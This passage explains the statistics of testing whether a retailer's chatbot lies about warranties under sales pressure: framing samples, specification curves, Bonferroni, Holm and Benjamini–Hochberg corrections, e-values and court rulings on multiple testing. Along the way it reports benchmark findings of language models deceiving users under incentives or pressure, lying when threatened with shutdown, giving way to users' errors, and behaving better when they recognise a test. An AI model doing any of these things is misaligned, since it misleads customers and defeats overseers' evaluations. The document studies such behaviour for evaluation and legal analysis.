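Wording has little influence on some tests. Messing found that accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt versions. In a safety benchmark, rewording the grader's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, while the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8%. An expert can't use someone else's test to show that wording has a large or small effect on the disputed chatbot, and has to measure the effect on that chatbot.

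Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, the overall rates of active deception were similar in Chinese (57.1%) and English (58.8%), but individual models differed by language. Qwen3.7-Max deceived 12.8 points more often in English, while Kimi-K2.6 deceived 5.0 points more often in Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped users deceive others in 90.8% of cases both with and without pressure, yet its rate was 13.3 points higher in Chinese than in English. A retailer whose chatbot serves customers in two languages would need separate results for each.

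### Framings as a sample

Testing twenty rewordings of a sales quota shows only how the chatbot responds to that kind of pressure. The retailer might instead have used another framing, such as threatening to replace the chatbot, praising it for high revenue, or telling it that a rival shop was winning. A claim about the chatbot's general tendency treats the tested framings as a sample from a wider set.

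The effect measured in one framing has three parts: the average effect across all framings, this framing's departure from that average, and run-to-run error. When the expert averages over several framings, the departures partly cancel, and so do the errors. If each framing has its own scenarios,

variance of the average effect = (between-framing variance ÷ number of framings) + (variance of one pair's difference ÷ total number of pairs)

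Adding more pairs shrinks only the second term. Suppose the true effects vary between framings with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five framings, the first term alone gives a standard error of 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points, no matter how many pairs the expert adds.

The expert also has to estimate the 10-point standard deviation from the same five framings, so the interval should use Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. With five framings, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the margin is about 12.4 points. An average rise of 9 points is then compatible with a true effect from about −3 to 21 points, including no effect. With 25 framings, the standard error falls to 2 points and the margin to about 4.

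The next table assumes a fixed total of 1,000 matched pairs, as noisy as those in the warranty test, and an average rise of 9 points.

| Framings | Pairs per framing | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.6 | −3.8 to 21.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.4 | 1.4 to 16.6 |
| 25 | 40 | 2.3 | 4.2 to 13.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 | 5.3 to 12.7 |

Every row has the same number of answers, but the interval in the last row is less than a third as wide as in the first. The table has no row for one framing, because a single framing can't show how much framings differ. The original interval of 3.8 to 14.2 points is correct for that one sales paragraph but gives no information about the others.

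In Messing's simulations, an ordinary 95% interval that leaves out variance from prompts and graders gets narrower as test items are added, but contains the true value less often, because adding items doesn't reduce that variance. A party that answers criticism by tripling the number of scenarios can therefore end up with a result that looks more precise but is less reliable.

The 10-point figure is an assumption, but not an excessive one, since the averages for the five kinds of pressure in Islam and colleagues' table have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

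### What tests with several framings have found

*Lying to Win*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, varies the stakes while keeping everything else the same. A model picks an object from a short list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The testers then copy the conversation and ask about a different object in each copy. If the model denies having picked any of the objects, it has contradicted itself, and the test counts this as deception. Each reply also names the chosen object, which avoids the problem in Shkolnikov's guessing game, where there was no secret choice to lie about.

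In the earlier figures, only the shutdown threat had a large effect, and only on two of the three models. The test used one wording for each kind of stakes, so it can't distinguish the effect of a shutdown threat from the effect of the particular sentence used.

The threat's effect also varied greatly with the objects in the game. Qwen 3 235B denied everything in 17% of games about vehicles and clothing, 45% of those about planets and 83% of those about cutlery, though the cutlery figure comes from only six games. Treating all 300 games as independent gives an interval of about 36% to 48% around the overall rate of 42%. Treating the ten object categories as the sample gives an average of 43% with an interval of about 27% to 60%, nearly three times as wide. Given this variation, a plaintiff's expert should expect rates to differ between topics such as water damage and repair times too.

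The broadest comparison of framings is from October 2026. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, built 1,532 matched pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. One version of each pair is neutral, and the other adds one of four conditions:

- pressure, such as a deadline with the threat of replacement
- an incentive, such as a higher ranking
- an opportunity, meaning that nobody will check the work
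- a conflict between honesty and another goal

The nine models reported the results of tool use, wrote code, and managed long projects. The added condition raised the deception rate in all 27 combinations of model and type of work, by 41.6 points on average. The increases ranged from 8.5 points, for GLM 5.3-Flash on coding, to 96.6 points, for Grok 4.5 on long projects, where its rate went from 3.1% to 99.6%.

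In the tool-use tasks, incentives gave the highest deception rate in eight of the nine models, and pressure gave the lowest in the seven models not made by DeepSeek. But in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, pressure produced more deception than a reward. The tests used different models and tasks, and the label "pressure" covers different things. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* it can include a requirement to complete the task, which is close to an order. So a test with a threat to close the branch can't replace a test with a sales bonus, even if both experts call their condition "pressure".

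Adding more reasons to mislead doesn't reliably produce more deception. Xu and colleagues started with an incentive and then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while its open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the combined conditions made the invitation to deceive more obvious. They tested only one model and one order of adding the conditions, but the result undermines the assumption that a chatbot will deceive no more under a mild prompt than under an extreme one. If a retailer's expert finds that its chatbot answers honestly under many threats, that does not show that the chatbot would answer honestly under a simple sales target.

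The setting matters as well as the reason. In Xu and colleagues' results, the deception rate with the added conditions was 74.3% in medicine and the life sciences and 37.2% in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim. In the image study by Islam and colleagues, Grok 4.2 adopted the user's error in 36.9% of cases when the pressure came with the question, but in 10.8% when it came after the model had answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Single-question tests may therefore be inaccurate for a chatbot whose customers argue back.

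### Counting directions

A simpler check, called the sign test, is to count the framings in which the falsehood rate rose with the incentive. If the incentive had no effect in any framing, each would be as likely to show a rise as a fall, so the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test applies.

| Framings with a rise | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.12 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.04 |
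| 18 of 20 | 0.0004 |

A two-sided sign test, which counts how many framings show an effect in each direction, can't reach the 5% level with only five framings, even if all of them agree. A jury can follow this count much more easily than a *t* interval, and a single framing with a very large effect can't dominate it.

The count ignores how large each rise is, so it can mislead in both directions. Eighteen rises of half a point would give the same p-value as eighteen rises of 30 points. And if pressure makes a chatbot lie much more in five framings and has no effect in the other 15, about half of those 15 will still show small rises by chance. The total will then be around 12 or 13 out of 20, and the count will probably miss a serious problem.

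The shutdown threat in *Lying to Win* raised the deception rates of Qwen and Gemini in all ten object categories (p = 0.002 for each model). This is good evidence that the threat's effect holds across topics, but it is no evidence about other threats, because all ten categories used the same sentence and so tested only one framing. Five sales quotas that differ only in the number of phones are also one framing.

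### Specification curves

Besides the wording and framing, an expert chooses the model version, the temperature, the scoring rule and the analysis. One complete set of these choices is a specification, and a specification curve shows the results of every reasonable specification together.

To build a specification curve for the warranty chatbot, the expert might list ten framings, four wordings of each, three temperature settings and two scoring rules, which makes 240 specifications. The expert calculates the rise in the falsehood rate for each and plots the results from smallest to largest, with their confidence intervals. A grid underneath marks the choices behind each point. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 analyses this way, all by AI agents working on the same survey data about immigration and welfare. Some found a positive effect and others a negative one, and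 no single choice in the grid fully separated the two groups.

*IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying such analyses, distinguishes readers of the curve who focus on the estimates from those who focus on the specifications. In the warranty case, a reader of the estimates would ask how many of the 240 results are above zero and what the median is. A reader of the specifications would ask which choices put results at the low end. If nearly all the results near zero come from the mildest framings, the curve supports the plaintiff's explanation. If they come from one scoring rule, the dispute is about grading. *IPMAN* argues that current displays poorly support the second reading, which is the one most scholars favour.

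An expert can't run a sign test on the 240 results, because they are far from independent. The two scoring rules grade the same answers, and all the specifications share the same scenarios, so one unlucky batch of scenarios can push most of the curve upwards. The usual remedy is to swap the "neutral" and "pressure" labels at random within each scenario, using the same swap in every specification, and rebuild the curve. After repeating this several thousand times, the expert can estimate how often random labels give a curve as lopsided as the real one.

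Crainic, Yee and Koh adapted the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at ICML 2026. Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and the three tested whether the models' answers showed the expected gap between Democrats and Republicans. Six models and different personas, question framings, temperatures and other choices gave 2,592 possible combinations. On three questions from a 2024 American election survey, using 600 specifications, the gap went in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases. A reshuffling test put the threshold for chance at about 49%.

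On gun control, question framing explained about two and a half times as much of the variance as the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. Agreement on the direction of an effect also didn't guarantee that its size was right. On the well-posed questions, the models' partisan gaps were 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as those of the real respondents. A pressure test could have the same flaw. Nearly every specification could show a rise, and all of them could overstate it because every scenario is artificial.

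A curve can also expose a result that only looks general. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 specifications of an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed the human pattern and reported a consistent finding, which Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness". Agreement among three framings in an expert's report therefore means little unless the court knows how many others the expert tried.

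### When one realistic framing is enough

The retailer's chatbot ran on one set of instructions, so the customer's lawyers may reasonably ask why they should test 25 invented ones. Statistical reasoning partly supports their objection. Messing treats prompt versions as a random sample because testers usually want to generalise to other prompts, but treats the choice of model as fixed because testers choose models on purpose and don't want to generalise to all models. In a claim about this retailer's warranty answers, the retailer's instructions are fixed in the same way. If it used three versions during the relevant months, those three are the whole set, not a sample, so the between-framing term disappears from the formula.

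An average over invented framings can't replace a test of the retailer's real instructions. With an average rise of 9 points and a standard deviation of 10 across 25 tested framings, the effect in another framing could still be anywhere from about −12 to 30 points. The retailer's framing could have no effect or be one of the worst. A court applying *Daubert*'s requirement of fit should therefore give more weight to a test of the real instructions than to the average.

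The same reasoning limits how far the plaintiff can rely on dramatic results. Wu and colleagues object that tests which prompt a model with a reason to lie may not reflect real use, and that people can avoid such prompts. This is a good answer to an expert who threatened the chatbot with shutdown, but it doesn't help a retailer that wrote the sales target itself.

Even with the instructions fixed, the customers' questions and the neutral condition can still vary. Customers word their questions in many ways, from "Is water damage covered?" to "I take my phone kayaking, will I be OK?" Any test uses only a sample of these wordings, so the expert needs many of them, preferably from real conversations. The expert also still has to invent the neutral condition, because nobody at the retailer wrote a version of the instructions without the sales target. The paraphrase control on the neutral side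 is therefore as necessary as before.

A claim about the chatbot in general needs the wider sample of framings. If the customer sues the company that built the underlying model, alleging that the model misleads people whenever money is at stake, tests using one shop's instructions show only that this can happen. The developer could blame the shop's wording, and only the wider sample would show whether that was right. In a claim against the retailer, the wider sample matters less, but it can help explain why the real instructions had their effect, for example by showing whether the falsehoods appear with every mention of a target or only with the phrase "whatever it takes".

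## Correcting for many comparisons in one report

An expert who tests the warranty chatbot under 20 framings has 20 p-values to report. Suppose the expert discloses all of them, and suppose the chatbot in fact ignores pressure completely. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result where no effect exists, and a 95% chance of avoiding one. If the tests are independent, the chance that all k of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

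1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Independent tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of at least one false positive** | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

If an expert runs independent tests of 20 framings at the 0.05 level on a chatbot whose falsehoods do not respond to pressure, at least one result will be "significant" nearly two times in three. The average number of false positives is 20 × 0.05, or one.

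Tests in one report are seldom independent, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive but not the average number of false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares four models in pairs, which takes six tests. The formula for independent tests gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive, but the rate in simulation was about 19% because the pairs share models. Tests that compare several framings with the same set of neutral answers are related in a similar way. If the chatbot happens to make few errors in the neutral condition, every framing looks worse, so an expert may find four significant framings that all result from the same chance variation.

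### Choosing the family

Comparing two versions of the model under five framings with two scoring rules requires 20 tests. If the expert also splits the results by topic (water damage, screens, repairs and returns), there are 80 tests and an average of four false positives.

A correction depends on the number of tests in the family, which is the set of tests that an expert corrects together because any one of them could have served as the finding. *evalci* ranks nine models on a knowledge test and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs because the software compared them all. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for both kinds of family, neighbours only and all pairs, and declares them before looking at any p-values. The choice of family can decide a case, since under the simplest correction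 the warranty chatbot's p-value of 0.0014 is significant in a family of 8 but not in a family of 36.

The plaintiff will therefore argue for a small family of tests and the retailer for a large one. A workable rule is to include every test that the party would have offered as proof of the same claim if the result had been significant. Under that rule, five sales framings belong together. The rule excludes a control paragraph about carpets, since the plaintiff would never present a rise there as proof of a sales motive, and it also excludes 28 tests of the chatbot's politeness. *SWE-DeceptionBench* similarly corrected its comparisons for active and passive deception separately.

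Whether a correction is needed also depends on the claim. Claiming that the chatbot responds to at least one of these framings requires a correction, because each extra framing adds another chance of a false positive, whereas claiming that it responds to every framing doesn't, provided each test is significant on its own at the 5% level. If the chatbot doesn't respond to one of the framings, that test has only a 5% chance of being significant, so the chance that every test is significant is at most 5%.

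### Bonferroni and Holm

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by that number. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of each test's chance of a false positive. With k tests at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ k, that sum is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

The warranty chatbot's p-value is 0.00143 before rounding. Multiplied by 34 it is 0.0487, and multiplied by 35 it is 0.0501, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level in a family of 34 tests but not in a family of 35. A judge shouldn't make much of that difference, since the evidence is practically the same either way.

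Confidence intervals need the same correction if the expert presents many of them. The interval for the chatbot's 9-point rise runs from 3.8 to 14.2 points on its own, but from about 0.9 to 17.1 points if the expert wants 95% confidence that all 20 intervals in a report contain their true values. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares correction methods for AI tests, recommends Šidák's method for such intervals in samples under 100. This method is similar to Bonferroni's but solves the false-positive formula for the threshold, which gives 0.00256 for 20 tests instead of 0.0025.

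**Holm's method** is less strict. The expert sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The table applies both methods to four framings.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Bonferroni result | Holm threshold | Holm result |
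|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | Significant | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Significant | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | Not significant | 0.025 | Significant |
| 0.04 | 0.0125 | Not significant | 0.05 | Significant |

Holm's method keeps the same 5% guarantee, though it may look too generous. When the method first accepts a framing without a real effect, every framing accepted earlier has a real effect, so all the framings without one are still in the list. The threshold at that step is 0.05 divided by the length of the remaining list, which is at most 0.05 divided by the number of framings without an effect. Bonferroni's argument, applied to those framings alone, then shows that the risk of accepting any of them is at most 5%.

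Since Holm's method finds everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, an expert has little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. The choice can change a conclusion. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of automatic grading, switching between the two methods changed which decision rule qualified, with the same data and the same 5% level. Holm's method is also sensitive to its first step. If the two smallest p-values in the table were both 0.013, instead of 0.001 and 0.012, the method would stop at the first step and find none of the four results significant.

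Software often reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which can look like a mistake because some of them repeat. For the four framings they are 0.004, 0.036, 0.036 and 0.04. The third would be 0.014 × 2, or 0.028, but an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so it is raised to 0.036. Three of the eight gaps in *evalci*'s ranking have the same adjusted value, 0.065, for this reason.

### False discovery rate

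Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive in the family. Other methods limit the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false positives among the results an expert declares significant. In the best known of these, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the expert ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than rank × 0.05 ÷ number of tests. The expert then declares every result up to that rank significant.

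Suppose five of 20 framings have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.011, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant, because the second p-value, 0.004, is above its threshold of 0.05 ÷ 19, or about 0.0026. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all five are significant, because the fifth p-value, 0.011, is below its threshold of 5 × 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0125.

The procedure suits screening. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies it separately to each model to sort through many tests of whether the model's preferences are coherent. A retailer's engineers could use it to decide which of 200 draft instructions need a closer look, since a false lead would waste only an afternoon.

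Controlling the false discovery rate suits proof much less well. A plaintiff usually relies on one framing, and a 5% error rate averaged over a whole list doesn't mean a 5% risk of error for that framing. A party can also exploit the average by padding the list with easy findings. Suppose the smallest of ten p-values is 0.03, far above its threshold of 0.005. The expert then adds 30 framings that openly order the chatbot to lie, all with tiny p-values. The doubtful framing now ranks 31st of 40, so its threshold rises to 31 × 0.05 ÷ 40, or about 0.039, and it becomes a finding. Under Holm's method, its threshold would still be 0.005 after the 30 easy ones had passed.

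### Testing until the result turns significant

An expert can also make many comparisons with a single framing by checking the results repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false positive. For example, the expert might run 50 scenarios, get a p-value of 0.12, and then keep adding 10 more and rechecking until the p-value falls below 0.05.

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. They checked the results after every 10 pupils per group and stopped each trial at the first p-value below 0.05. This produced a false positive in 19.5% of trials by 100 pupils per group and in 37.6% by 1,000. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false positive is certain if the checking continues indefinitely.

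Clinical trials solve the problem by planning their checks of the data in advance. Patra and Jha give the example of one look halfway through, which counts only if the p-value is below about 0.005, and a final look with a threshold of about 0.048. The total risk of a false positive stays at 5%, but only if nobody takes an extra look.

Newer methods allow any number of unplanned looks at the data. They measure the evidence by the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis. In the warranty test, the bettor would start with one dollar and bet on each scenario whose answer changes. Under the null hypothesis, as in McNemar's test, each change is a fair coin toss. The bettor expects three in four of the changed answers to turn false, so each bet multiplies the money by 1.5 when an answer turns false and by 0.5 when it doesn't. If the null hypothesis is true, those two multipliers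 average 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain.

The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped at 20 dollars would end with more than one dollar on average, which can't happen in a fair game. The expert can therefore check after every scenario, stop whenever the total reaches 20, and still have a false-positive risk of at most 5%. With 24 scenarios turning false and 6 turning true, the total is 1.5²⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 263 dollars. Statisticians call this total an **e-value**. The bettor has to fix the odds before seeing the answers, because the 5% limit wouldn't hold if the expert chose "three in four" after seeing the 24 to 6 split.

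The bettor may also switch framings between bets, choosing whichever looks most promising, as long as every bet counts towards the same total. If the chatbot responds to none of the framings, each bet is still fair. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence that the chatbot responds to at least one framing, but it doesn't show which one.

Zhou and colleagues tested a related method on a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. Their automated auditor chose each case based on earlier results and learned to focus on the weak categories. In some experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. They also warn that a system can pass an audit because the auditor searched badly, so a retailer can't present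 a low total as proof of honesty.

The betting method's flexibility makes it slower to detect a real effect. In Patra and Jha's simulation of an app with a real but small effect, the betting method detected the effect in about 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that size. By 1,000 pupils per group, the betting method detected it in 92%. If the method is challenged as too new, an expert can cite *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), which shows that its simplest form is the same as the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s.

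### What courts have required

In the leading US appellate decision on correction, *Rudolph Karlo, et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), workers over 50 argued that a 2009 round of layoffs had fallen more heavily on older employees. Their expert, Michael Campion, compared workers above and below the ages of 40, 45, 50 and 55. The difference at 40 was not significant (p = 0.13), but the other three were, with p-values between about 0.014 and 0.032.

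The company's expert said that Campion should have used Bonferroni's threshold for five age groups, 0.01, which none of the results met. Campion replied that he had tested four groups, because only 14 people over 60 had lost their jobs. The results also failed Bonferroni's threshold for four groups, 0.0125, because the smallest p-value was 0.014. Holm's method would have given the same outcome, since it starts with the same threshold. But all three results would have been significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method for four groups, because the largest of their p-values was below the method's third threshold, 0.0375.

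The trial judge excluded Campion's analysis as "data-snooping, plain and simple". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the judge had applied "an incorrectly rigorous standard for reliability" by treating the missing adjustment as automatic grounds for exclusion, and sent the question back. In some cases, the court said, a missing adjustment only reduces the weight of the evidence, but in others it may be serious enough to justify exclusion. The court cited a Texas securities case, *Erica P. John Fund v. Halliburton* (2015), in which the judge applied Holm's method because the expert had made so many comparisons. An article cited in that case put the danger zone at 20 to 40 comparisons or more, and many pressure tests would make that many.

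Kaye, who co-wrote the judges' reference guide, criticised the ruling in a commentary. The chance of five heads in five tosses of a fair coin is about 3%, he noted, but someone who gets five attempts will succeed about 15% of the time. He agreed that Bonferroni is only the simplest of many adjustments. But Campion had apparently offered no other, so Kaye couldn't see why excluding the testimony was an abuse of discretion. In his view a judge should be free to stop an expert from calling results significant without accounting for the number of tests. He made an exception for results so strong that the adjustment hardly matters, such as a p-value of 0.001 that becomes 0.005. The warranty chatbot's result would qualify in a family of five, where its p-value of 0.0014 becomes about 0.007.

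Kaye also noted, in the workers' favour, that if the five tests had been independent, three or more would have come out significant by chance only about once in 860 tries. But the tests were not independent. Anyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so the three results were partly the same result counted three times.

*Karlo* binds only courts in the Third Circuit, and it predates a 2023 amendment to Rule 702. The amended rule requires the party offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of the method. This makes it harder for a judge to leave a missing correction for the jury to weigh.

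All of these corrections need a known number of tests. Kaye and Stern write that no general solution exists for multiple comparisons, and that the existing methods are of little help when analysts have tried and rejected a variety of models before settling on one. An analyst who drops one scoring rule because the results looked odd, then rewrites a framing because of what the new scores showed, has no definite number of tests to correct for. Kaye and Stern advise courts to ask how the analysts arrived at their model, and not to be "overly impressed" by claims of significance. The corrections also cannot account for comparisons that a party never discloses.

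### When correction hides a real effect

Some statisticians and epidemiologists object to routine correction because it makes real effects harder to find. To measure how much harder, Patra and Jha simulated studies with 20 outcomes, three of which had a real effect.

| Method | Real effects found, out of 3 | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 2.43 | 58% |
| **Bonferroni** | 1.27 | 4% |
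| **Holm** | 1.29 | 5% |
| **Benjamini–Hochberg** | 1.54 | 11% |

Bonferroni and Holm missed more than half of the real effects. Bonferroni would also weaken the warranty test. With 200 scenarios, the test has almost a nine in ten chance of detecting the 9-point rise by itself, but about a six in ten chance as one of 20 comparisons. A retailer could exploit this by insisting on a large family of comparisons and then presenting the resulting "no significant effect" as good news.

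Testing more scenarios solves part of the problem, and the increase needed is smaller than one might expect. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. By the earlier formula, the warranty test would need about 295 scenarios per framing instead of 140.

A plaintiff can avoid a stricter threshold by naming one primary comparison in advance, such as the retailer's real sales instructions against the same instructions without the target. That test uses the full 5% threshold, however many others the expert runs, provided the expert doesn't substitute another if it fails. The expert can also name an order in advance, such as the real instructions, then the sales bonus, then the threat of closure. Each test uses the 5% threshold, and the expert stops claiming significance at the first failure. The expert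 can't report any false positive without first getting one on the earliest framing that has no real effect, so the total risk stays at 5%.

A joint model of all the framings is better when the claim is about the chatbot's general tendency. The expert runs one test of the average rise instead of 20 separate tests, allowing for the variance between framings described earlier. The appeals court in *Karlo* similarly noted that a model can treat age as continuous and so avoid "arbitrary" age groups.

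A joint model also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the most dramatic framing. It pulls each framing's measured rise towards the average, keeping this share of the gap:

between-framing variance ÷ (between-framing variance + error variance)

Suppose the average rise is 9 points, and one framing with only 40 matched pairs shows a rise of 29. The standard error for 40 pairs is about 6 points. If true effects differ between framings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the adjusted estimate keeps 100 ÷ 136, or about 0.74, of the 20-point gap above the average, and falls to about 24. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, it keeps 0.2 of the gap and falls to about 13, because most of the gap was probably luck.

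This adjustment assumes that the expert has no prior reason to expect one framing to differ from the rest. That assumption fails for the retailer's real instructions if an expert invented the other 19 framings. Mild invented framings would lower the estimate for the real instructions, and extreme ones would raise it. The expert should therefore leave the real instructions out of the joint model.

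## How each side can search for a favourable result

Holm's method can correct for 20 framings only if the expert discloses having tried 20. If an expert tries 100 and reports only the one that stood out, the judge sees one p-value and cannot correct it. How misleading that p-value is depends on whether the framing stood out by chance or because it really affects the chatbot more than the others do.

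### When the winning framing was lucky

James Scott, who teaches data science, uses coin flips to explain the danger in his essay *Multiple Testing in Litigation*. If he asks one student to flip a coin eight times and she gets eight heads, he has reason to be suspicious, because a fair coin does that once in 256 attempts. If he asks 700 students to do the same and looks for eight heads, he will find at least one case about 94% of the time. On average, 2.7 students will get eight heads.

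Scott's legal example is an expert who combs through years of complaints about an invented brand of toaster oven. The expert finds that one model, sold through one retailer and assembled in one six-month period, drew many complaints containing the words "smoke" and "burning". The finding may be powerful if the plaintiff named that model and period before anyone looked at the data. It is much weaker if the expert sliced the records by model, retailer, factory and search term until something alarming appeared. The table in the expert's report looks the same either way, so Scott would have the cross-examiner ask whether the expert chose the model, months and search words before seeing the complaints, and how many other combinations the expert examined.

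An expert can find a favourable result even if a chatbot ignores pressure completely. Suppose the chatbot misstates 8% of the facts at random, with or without pressure, and the expert runs 200 scenarios in each condition for each of 100 framings. The measured change for each framing has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The largest of 100 such changes is typically about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is a rise of about 7 points with a p-value of about 0.01. The retailer's expert could search the same 100 results and find a framing that seems to reduce falsehoods by 7 points.

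Rerunning the test can expose a search for a favourable result by either side. A framing with no effect has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise the second time. The testers have to collect new answers in both conditions, because reusing the old neutral answers would carry over any chance error in them.

### When the winning framing really is different

Now suppose that every coin in the lecture hall is bent, some towards heads and some towards tails, with every degree of bias equally common. About 78 of the 700 students will get eight heads, and about 78 will get eight tails. A student who got eight heads has a 53% chance of doing so again if she flips the same coin eight more times. The results in both groups reflect real bias in the coins, although the coins in the room favour neither side on average.

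The spread between kinds of pressure in Islam and colleagues' image study suggests that framings differ in their true effects. Suppose a chatbot misstates 40% of the facts in the neutral condition. (The warranty chatbot's 8% is too low to fall by much.) Suppose also that the true effects of different framings average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the smallest about as far below. So the most damaging of 100 framings would raise the falsehood rate by about 25 points, to 65%, and the most flattering would lower it to about 15%.

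The plaintiff can truthfully present the first framing and the company can truthfully present the second. Trying more framings makes both results more extreme.

| Framings tried | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected largest rise (or fall), in points** | 0 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 39 |

The right-hand columns depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Real framings might include a few disastrous outliers, or there might be a limit that no wording can push the chatbot past.

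Correcting for the search doesn't remove either result. With 200 scenarios, a 25-point rise has a p-value of roughly one in a million, which is still about 0.0001 after Bonferroni's correction for 100 framings. The correction protects against mistaking no effect for an effect, and here the effect exists. A rerun doesn't remove it either, though it may find a smaller rise, because the framing that does best in a search has usually been helped by luck. With 200 scenarios per framing, the best measured rise would be about 28 points, and a rerun would give about 22. An opposing expert who repeated the test in good faith would have to concede the effect.

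The plaintiff's result supports the claim that one particular paragraph raises the falsehood rate by 20 points or more. It doesn't support the claim that pressure makes the chatbot lie, since pressure has no effect on average here. It is also almost no help in predicting the effect of a framing that nobody chose for its results, such as the retailer's real instructions, where the best prediction is no change, give or take about 20 points. A general claim requires the average effect, and the spread of effects, across framings that the expert chose without looking at the results.

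In *Credibility in Empirical Legal Analysis*, the law professor Bavli (2022) separates the harms of such searching into false positives and false impressions, and says both mislead readers into thinking that a result is significant and will replicate. The 25-point result creates a false impression that is harder to dispel, because the result is in fact significant and will replicate.

### The choices open to each side

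Framings are only one of the things that an expert can vary.

| | A plaintiff's expert could | A company's expert could |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure** | Escalate from a sales target to a threat of closure | Add a mild reminder that sales matter |
| **Scenarios** | Pick the topics on which the chatbot gives way most easily | Pick facts that it almost never misstates |
| **Runs** | Run each prompt ten times and count any false answer as a failure | Run a small test and report no significant difference |
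| **Version and settings** | Test the worst available model version at a high temperature | Test the latest version at temperature zero |
| **Scoring rule** | Count evasion and silence as deception | Count only flat contradictions, and excuse role-play |
| **Baseline** | Compare with bare factual questions | Write a confusing neutral prompt that causes errors of its own |

Several of these choices can change the result substantially even when neither side is searching for a favourable one, as the ten-run scoring of MASK, the bare-question baseline and the 50-scenario test all did.

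A company can also make a test easy to recognise, which helps if its model behaves better in tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's report. An expert could do this unintentionally by writing stilted prompts full of invented company names. The rate of falsehoods would stay low in a rerun, because the model would presumably recognise the test again.

The larger difference between the two sides is their access to the model. An outside expert pays for each answer, can test only the versions on sale and may break the terms of service by doing so. The developer can test unreleased versions, run millions of prompts on its own computers and consult records of real conversations. Outsiders do not know how many tests it ran before choosing one to show.

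A jury that averaged the two sides' results would land somewhere near the truth if both had searched equally hard, but not if one had searched harder. Suppose pressure on the chatbot with the 40% baseline causes an average rise of 9 points, with the same 10-point spread between framings. The plaintiff's expert tries 10 framings and finds one with a rise of about 24 points. The developer tries 10,000 and finds one with a fall of about 30. The average of the two results is a fall of 3 points, so the jury would conclude that pressure makes the chatbot slightly more honest.

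Experts can search for a favourable result without being dishonest. Bavli thinks that many researchers who fish for results don't realise they are doing it, and that lawyers often regard the practice as a natural part of an adversarial system. He compares opposing experts to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side searches because the other might. The jury then trusts neither expert and may decide on something other than the merits of their testimony.

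### Searching through graders and prompts

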